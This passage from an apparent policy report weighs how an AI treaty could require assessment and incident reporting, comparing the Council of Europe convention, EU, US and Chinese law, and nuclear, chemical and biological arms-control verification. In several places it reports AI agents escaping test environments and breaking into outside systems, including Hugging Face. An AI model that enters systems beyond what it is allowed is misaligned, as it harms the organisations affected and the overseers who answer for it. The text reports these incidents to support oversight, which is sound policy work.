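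The article leaves most of the method to governments. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that parties may set categories of risk in regulation, have developers and users carry out the assessments, or do both. Testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. Each party also decides whether a use of AI is incompatible with human rights and whether to ban it.

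The article does not single out frontier models or set a standard that systems must meet. A system that could help someone attack a power grid threatens human rights because people might die, but a government could assess it mainly for discrimination and privacy and still claim to have used an appropriate method.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but gives parties wide discretion over other companies, including private developers. Each party can either apply the treaty's principles to these companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Either way, it must address the risks their activities create, so *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) goes slightly too far in describing most private-sector activity as exempt. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence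 and Human Rights* records that the EU will meet this duty through its AI Act, that Norway will apply the principles to private companies, and that Ukraine will take other measures.

Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, so an intelligence agency could use a powerful hacking model without an assessment under Article 16. The exemption, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, is given on the understanding that these activities will comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

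These exceptions came out of a bargain. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators wanted to include national security uses but resisted binding duties for private companies, while the European Commission wanted to cover companies but insisted on exempting national security. Frontier AI is developed largely by private companies and has obvious military uses, so negotiators of a stricter treaty would face both disputes almost immediately.

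Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That qualification might cover a test like the one during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company that trusted its test environment would probably conclude beforehand that the exemption applied. It is also unclear whether a model counts as available once the developer's own staff use it every day.

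Once the treaty takes effect, each party must submit its first report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and report periodically after that. The reports describe what the government has done to apply the convention, not test results for individual systems. The conference can give advice and interpret terms, but the Council of Europe says the conference's recommendations are not legally binding. The conference meets only when a majority of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers requests it. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly, say the arrangement has no strict enforcement criteria.

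The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only party to have done so in the Dutch Treaty Database's record of 23 October. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four had arrived on 23 October, the treaty's waiting period would have delayed its entry into force until February 2027.

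Signatures came much faster. The database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, and governments gain some credit for signing before they have to change anything. Portfolio suggests that governments may also be wary of the conference, which could gradually develop shared expectations about what compliance means. Governments would have far more reason to hesitate over a treaty with criminal penalties and outside access to laboratories.

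### Who keeps the final decision

| Treaty | Who assesses | Who sees the result | Who can forbid the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | The state acquiring the weapon | Nobody outside, unless the state chooses to share it | That state |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | The operator, with review by the national regulator | Other parties see a national report | The national regulator |
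| Espoo Convention | Usually the developer, under the host state's rules | Affected states and their public | The host state |
| High Seas Treaty | The state with jurisdiction or control, or somebody acting for it | Other parties and the public | That state |
| Cartagena Protocol | The importing state, or the exporter at its request | The importing state, with a summary for other parties | The importing state, at its own border |
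| Chicago Convention | The manufacturer and national authorities | Authorities asked to recognise the certificate | The certifying state, and other states if standards fall short |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Each party decides | Other parties would see a report on its measures | Each party |

Five of the seven treaties leave the decision with the state responsible for the activity. The other two, the Cartagena Protocol and the Chicago Convention, let another state refuse only the entry of a product or aircraft. None of the seven lets a foreign government or an international body halt an activity inside a country that wants it to continue.

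An AI treaty that only required assessment and reports would therefore resemble many existing treaties. MIRI's drafts, which would have foreign officials approve training runs, would go well beyond all seven. A more moderate draft could combine the compulsory national licence used in nuclear safety, the High Seas Treaty's period for objections, and the right in aviation to reject another country's certificate. Other states could then keep an American or Chinese system out of their markets, but its own government could still approve it for use at home, including inside the company that built it.

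## What would each state have to do at home and report abroad?

If each government keeps the final decision over AI on its own territory, the treaty can do little that domestic law doesn't provide for. A parliament preparing to ratify it would need to pass a statute that:

1. requires developers to have covered systems assessed and makes evasion an offence,
2. names a national authority and pays for technical staff who can run tests or check somebody else's,
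3. applies to domestic companies, data centres on the state's territory, and foreign companies that offer covered systems there,
4. lets the authority delay, restrict or stop deployment, including inside the developer's company,
5. protects employees who report violations,
6. sets rules for the systems that the state's own armed forces and intelligence agencies build or use.

Jurisdiction is complicated because AI companies work across borders. Suppose an American company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates and sells access to it in Germany. The company's home state, the state hosting the data centre and the state where it sells access could all claim authority. The developer might then face three assessments, or each government might assume that another had done the work. A treaty could make the home state responsible for the assessment and let Germany refuse a model that nobody had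 assessed. If the home state hadn't joined the treaty, the duty could pass to the state hosting the data centre.

A state that hosts data centres would need to know what customers were doing with the computers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licensing data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

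Employees may be the only people outside management who know that their company has skipped an assessment. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report to their own government, but an engineer who sent test results to an international body could break a confidentiality agreement and, in some countries, commit a crime by revealing trade or state secrets. Each state would have to make that disclosure lawful. Otherwise, engineers could safely report only to their own government, which might be protecting the company.

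Governments usually leave their own military systems out of AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions for defence and national security across its sample. It notes that agencies in these fields often use unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule exists.

Trager and colleagues also exclude military AI, but only systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes. If an army bought a commercial model, that model would already have gone through the civilian process. This is better than exempting any model the military uses, because private companies develop most frontier AI. A treaty could require states to review the systems they build themselves internally, as Additional Protocol I does for weapons, and to declare that they had done so. Other governments would have few ways to check the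 declaration.

### The European Union

The EU already has most of the law it would need. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test the models, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market.

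The AI Omnibus, a package amending the EU AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

Developers can meet their duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They don't need approval, so the system works as a conditional halt. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The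 office has also launched whistleblower and complaint tools.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If an assessment took six people 20 working days, 36 people working 220 days a year could complete

36 × 220 ÷ (6 × 20) = 66 assessments a year,

provided they did nothing else. That would probably be enough for the frontier models released in a year. But if ten companies each updated an internal model every month, the unit would face another 120 assessments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

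The AI Act has a serious gap because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The lawyer Stijn Huijts therefore argues that incidents in controlled tests may fall outside the Act, according to a summary on PYMNTS. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that other experts also doubt the Act covers the summer's escapes. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market.

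Even if a court accepts the official's reading, the developer's duties would begin after the escape, so that reading would not close the gap for a treaty on pre-deployment assessment. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

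### The United States

American federal law imposes no general duty to assess frontier models. June's Executive Order 14409 gives the government 30 days for a voluntary review. An earlier draft would have given it 90, according to Tom's Hardware. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that with classified thresholds the government could widen or narrow the review without public notice. The firm also asks whether officials might use the review to extract concessions from developers.

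Six companies agreed in the September White House accord to internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and supervision by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not specify a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

The government can still stop a deployment. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality. The department ended the restriction 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described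 the directive as an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

A government with jurisdiction over a developer can evidently cut customers off from a leading model without a treaty or even an AI safety law. But export controls are a poor substitute for an assessment law. They restrict who may receive a technology, and the directive did not forbid Americans to use the same models. Customers abroad lost access, and their governments had no part in the decision. A treaty could require a government that stops a deployment to state its reasons, allow an appeal and tell other parties what danger it found.

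The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would come closer. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. It covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would cover internal models, which the EU's rules mostly miss. However, the secretary would need evidence of imminent catastrophe, and a developer that had skipped its tests might have produced none. A treaty would also need to allow states to stop deployment because the required assessment had not taken place.

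Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems, which is closer to the offence the treaty would require. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

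### State laws and China

California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before releasing a new model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury.

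The law protects whistleblowers and lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation, but it gives officials no power to block a release. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

Neither state could join the treaty, because the US Constitution reserves treaty-making to the federal government. The federal government would therefore answer to the other parties for any developer that state laws missed. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, but in November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed allowing more protective state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. This would suit a treaty, which would also set minimum requirements, but developers would still have to follow different rules in different states.

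China already runs something close to a permit system for public chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the company waits for the authorities to accept the filing before launching the service. Regulators can also order a company to suspend a service.

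But the official testing standard mostly covers illegal or politically unwelcome content, discrimination and infringement of personal and commercial rights. Its list of 31 risks does not include a model's ability to break into a network. The rules also exempt organisations that don't offer their systems to the public. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not create a test for frontier models. To implement the treaty, China would mainly have to add tests for dangerous capabilities and extend its assessments to internal use.

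### Four reports to other governments

Under these laws, domestic officials receive information. A treaty would require each government to share some of it in reports that other governments could compare. The table shows one possible scheme.

| Report | Contents | Deadline | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Developer, location, estimated compute, planned dates and responsible authority | 30 days before training starts | The international body, which tells other parties only that a run is planned |
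| Assessment summary | Who tested the system and how hard they tried, results for each danger, safeguards, and the authority's decision | After the decision and at least 10 days before deployment | All parties, with sensitive details held by the national authority |
| Serious incident | What happened, which system and countries were involved, the likely cause and the response | First notice within 24 hours of discovery, a fuller report within 15 days, then updates | Affected states and the international body at once, other parties soon afterwards |
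| Annual implementation report | Laws, staff and budget, numbers of systems assessed, refused and exempted, and enforcement action | Once a year | The public |

The 30-day notice period comes from MIRI's web draft, but under this treaty nobody abroad could refuse or delay the run. The incident deadlines follow California's, although California applies the 24-hour limit only to imminent danger.

Developers would object most to the advance notice, because a competitor could learn a lot from the size and date of a training run. The international body could publish yearly totals instead of individual notices. It would also need penalties for staff who leaked information, since a government might reasonably withhold details from a body that couldn't keep them secret.

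An assessment summary should leave out details that could help an attacker. For example, it should report that a model got through a simulated company network without describing the weakness it used. It would also need enough detail about testing effort for another institute to judge whether a low score was reliable. The annual report would give other governments a separate reason to question a country's assessments. If a country with several large developers reported two technical staff and no refusals in three years, they could reasonably doubt its assessments.

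### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

The best model for incident reports is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which followed the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force a month later. It needed the consent of only three states, which could give it by signature alone. It has 133 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020).

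The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another state's safety. The state with jurisdiction must then "forthwith notify" the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures, then send updates as the emergency develops.

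The agency passes the first notice to other governments and gives them the further information if they ask. Each party keeps a contact point available at all times. Recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying state supplied it in confidence. The notifying state must answer affected countries' questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

An AI treaty could copy nearly all of this. The duty to notify could begin when a covered system had harmed, or might harm, people or computers in another state. An unauthorised intrusion would count as harm. Under this rule, the United States would have had to notify Australia about the OpenAI agent on Australia's statistics portal. Article 3 of the nuclear convention also lets states voluntarily report other accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons. Governments could treat military AI incidents the same way, though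 they could easily ignore a voluntary rule.

Drafters would need to add a duty to look for incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. A 24-hour reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have begun until Anthropic found these cases. The treaty should require developers to keep records of risky tests and check them within a set time.

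The nuclear convention also relies on the responsible government to report the accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. Neighbouring countries at least knew that something had happened, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not know that an AI system was involved, much less whose it was. An AI treaty should let the victim's government file a report too, and oblige other parties to ask their developers whether one of their systems could have carried out the attack.

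### What the international body would do with the reports

The body could be a registry that stores and forwards reports, a standard-setter, a certifier of national systems, or an authority that licenses individual AI systems. The staffing figures in this table are rough guesses.

| Role | Staff | Access | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | A few dozen, with someone on duty at all hours | Whatever states send | Few, mainly on budget and procedure |
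| Standard-setter | A similar office, plus experts lent by national institutes | Test methods and shared results | A rule for adopting and revising standards |
| Certifier of national systems | Perhaps 100 or more, including lawyers and AI evaluators | National laws, officials, records and a sample of assessments | A decision to grant, refuse or withdraw a country's certificate |
| Licensing authority | Several hundred, including security staff | Covered models and, in many cases, their weights | A decision on each system, with a rule for deadlock |

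States could create a registry quickly because it would not involve judging them. Without such judgment, however, the registry would not show whether a country that reported no incidents had none or had failed to report them. A standard-setting body would make the reports more useful by having institutes describe and score their tests in the same way, but it could not check whether an institute had followed the standard.

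A certifier would examine the national authority itself. Trager and colleagues would give this job to a new International AI Organization, which would check whether a state had put the agreed standards into law and could reliably enforce them. They borrow from the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries prevent money laundering. The task force reviews countries' laws, judges their results against 11 defined outcomes, and publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

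National regulators would license companies, models and data centres, so American and Chinese officials would not need routine access to each other's laboratories. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, but its own courts would impose any penalties.

For enforcement, certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also withhold AI chips from those countries. Trager and colleagues consider making these restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that failed to apply them would lose its own certificate. They acknowledge that if an important market left, others might follow.

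The import rule would be much easier to apply to an AI service than to ordinary goods, because a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a washing machine. A practical version would probably start with models and services that customers buy directly.

Voting would be difficult too. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for advanced nuclear states, while still giving other countries a say. They warn that powerful states' interests diverge more on AI than on nuclear power or aviation, and that a government might use monitoring to learn a rival's secrets. If the United States or China could veto the withdrawal of its own certificate, the organisation would have the least power over the countries where most of the leading developers are based.

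A licensing authority would not rely on national regulators, but it would need the most access and trust. It would have to test every covered system, protect the weights and decide quickly. It would also need the power to overrule a government that wanted its own company's model deployed. States are unlikely to grant that power soon, so certification is probably the strongest role worth attempting first.

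Some of the necessary work could begin without a treaty. Ten governments and the EU's AI Office can compare test results without one, and national AI safety institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Members have jointly tested the same models, partly to learn how the language and method of testing affect the results.

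The network could agree on a format for assessment summaries, keep a confidential list of incidents and lend evaluators to countries that have few. It cannot compel developers to cooperate or governments to report. It would also be poorly suited to certifying countries, because each institute would be judging the government that funds it.

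## How have nuclear and other arms treaties checked compliance?

A treaty that relies on governments to report on their own AI companies needs a way to catch a government that lies. Arms control negotiators have worked on this problem since the late 1950s, with mixed results. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures nuclear material in civil plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into chemical factories. American and Russian officers used to count the warheads on each other's missiles. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors.

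### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, parties without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. They must also accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, a duty that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty do not share. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both metals are fairly rare and give off radiation, so inspectors can track them.

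A state first declares its nuclear facilities and the material in each one. The operators keep accounts, and inspectors check them much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each part of a plant,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors find only 101 kg, the missing 9 kg exceeds the IAEA's "significant quantity", its estimate of how much a state needs to make one nuclear weapon. That quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Baker reports that critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

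A gap in the accounts doesn't prove that anybody took the material, because measurements contain errors. At a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put tamper-evident seals on containers, install cameras and compare the building with the plans the state submitted.

They don't have to measure every container precisely. If a state had removed material from one in ten of the cans in a large store, the chance that a random sample of 22 cans would include at least one of them is

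1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material, according to Baker. Its inspectors usually visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. They give at least 24 hours' notice and make some visits at random times. The agency had about $150 million for verification in 2022, a small budget for a system that covers nearly every country.

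Declarations can be useful even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation therapy rooms. According to the shipping documents, the barite was for acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor there.

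### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted IAEA inspectors to its declared facilities throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. According to Baker, Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons. Some of the programme's work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency had been visiting all along. Its inspectors had checked the declared buildings there but had no practical way to search the others.

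The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can adopt on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state must then also report its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some exceptions, they can also take environmental samples anywhere in the country, for example by wiping a cloth across a surface to pick up particles of enriched uranium.

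The IAEA still has to know where to look, and Baker concludes that it depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services. Relying on these tips is awkward for a neutral body, although an inspection can make a tip more credible than it would be coming from Washington alone. The Additional Protocol is also optional. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements. Of those 182, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and for 75 of these 137 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

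Governments may ignore good inspections. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and American investigators later reached the same conclusion as the agency.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Within months, the IAEA analysed samples and found that the declaration was false, because the plutonium and the waste did not match. North Korea had apparently separated plutonium several times and could have had much more than it admitted.

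In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and, under a 1994 agreement with the United States, froze its plutonium production while inspectors watched. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

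Other governments had more than 13 years' warning between the disputed samples and the explosion. They already knew that North Korea was hiding something but could not agree on what to do about it, so better chemical analysis would not have helped them much. An AI treaty with excellent tests could also fail if states could not agree on how to respond to the results.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran concealed its enrichment plant at Natanz until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Iran signed an Additional Protocol the next year and applied it voluntarily for a time, as the IAEA (2025) records, but never ratified it. In 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt certain activities and later imposed sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran accepted much closer monitoring under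 a 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then stopped observing its limits.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections at once and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. A chronology in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which reproduces an IAEA report in Persian, shows how attempts to resume inspections failed:

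- On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
- On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections.
- On 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran, the Iranian government declared the Cairo agreement over.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

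On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). In October the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, asked the council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

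Before the attacks of 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that level, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

This is the source of the common estimate of ten possible weapons, although Iran would have to enrich the uranium further. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). By November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. They had inspected the Bushehr power plant in September, but the agency did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards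 inspections*. This means it can no longer give other governments the assurance that safeguards exist to provide, though the wording does not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

Iran argues that it can't resume normal inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and it wants assurance that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. Grossi says that Iran may not suspend its safeguards obligations and that nobody should attack nuclear facilities.

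Drafters of an AI treaty should take Iran's safety concerns seriously, even though Iran may be using them as an excuse. A government that declares where its largest data centres are gives a future enemy a list of targets. It would be more willing to do so if the other parties promised not to attack the sites, though Iran has good reason to doubt such promises.

In 2023, Baker found no known major failure of the strongest nuclear safeguards, which combine a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol. Iran isn't quite a counterexample, because it had stopped applying its protocol by 2021 and inspectors were still measuring its declared stock until its nuclear sites were bombed. But Baker was assessing whether inspectors detected violations. Iran and North Korea show that detection can work reasonably well for years without giving other states a way to force compliance.

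### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons. It also regulates ordinary industry, because factories use some of the same ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, roughly according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. States must declare any chemical weapons they have and any plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. They must also make violations crimes under their own law.

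Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons normally give 48 hours' notice before visiting a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol, and 120 hours for Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities. Before the pandemic they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year. They also watched governments destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Destroying those stockpiles is probably the greatest practical success of any of these treaties.

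Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The suspected state has no right to refuse and gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can protect its secrets through "managed access", such as covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

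No government has requested a challenge inspection in the almost 30 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A government that accused another and found nothing would look foolish, and it might face a retaliatory request against one of its own laboratories. A suspicious government also usually has intelligence sources that it doesn't want to reveal. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

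MIRI's proposed AI treaty includes challenge inspections too. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, says a country could request one if another seemed to be building a secret data centre. Governments would have the same reasons to hesitate to request one. Inspections under an AI treaty might be used more often if the international body's own staff could start them, because no single government would have to make the accusation.

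Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, and other countries helped remove and destroy them within roughly a year. But OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018.

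Russia used its veto in 2017 to end the joint UN and OPCW inquiry that had been identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW identify them itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The suspension had little effect on a government fighting for its survival. Inspectors were invited to look for what that government had hidden only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government took over. The OPCW then estimated that there might be more than 100 undeclared sites to check.

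The Syrian record is partly encouraging. Inspectors verified the destruction of a large arsenal during a civil war, and the parties bypassed a veto because the OPCW takes such decisions by vote. An AI body could likewise be authorized to publish its findings without first seeking the Security Council's approval.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A culture of anthrax that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory may therefore be unlawful in a weapons programme. The convention set up no inspectorate. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. A support unit of about four people organises meetings and collects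 voluntary reports, which many governments don't send.

The Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach, but they could not get into the plant, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people in breach of the convention, became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

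Governments began negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. By 2001 they had a text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. The negotiations stopped without American support. According to War on the Rocks, negotiators had also argued over export controls.

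It also draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why the technology made those arguments harder. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and easy to recognize. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may stand in a factory full of valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out a weapon would therefore also learn about those processes.

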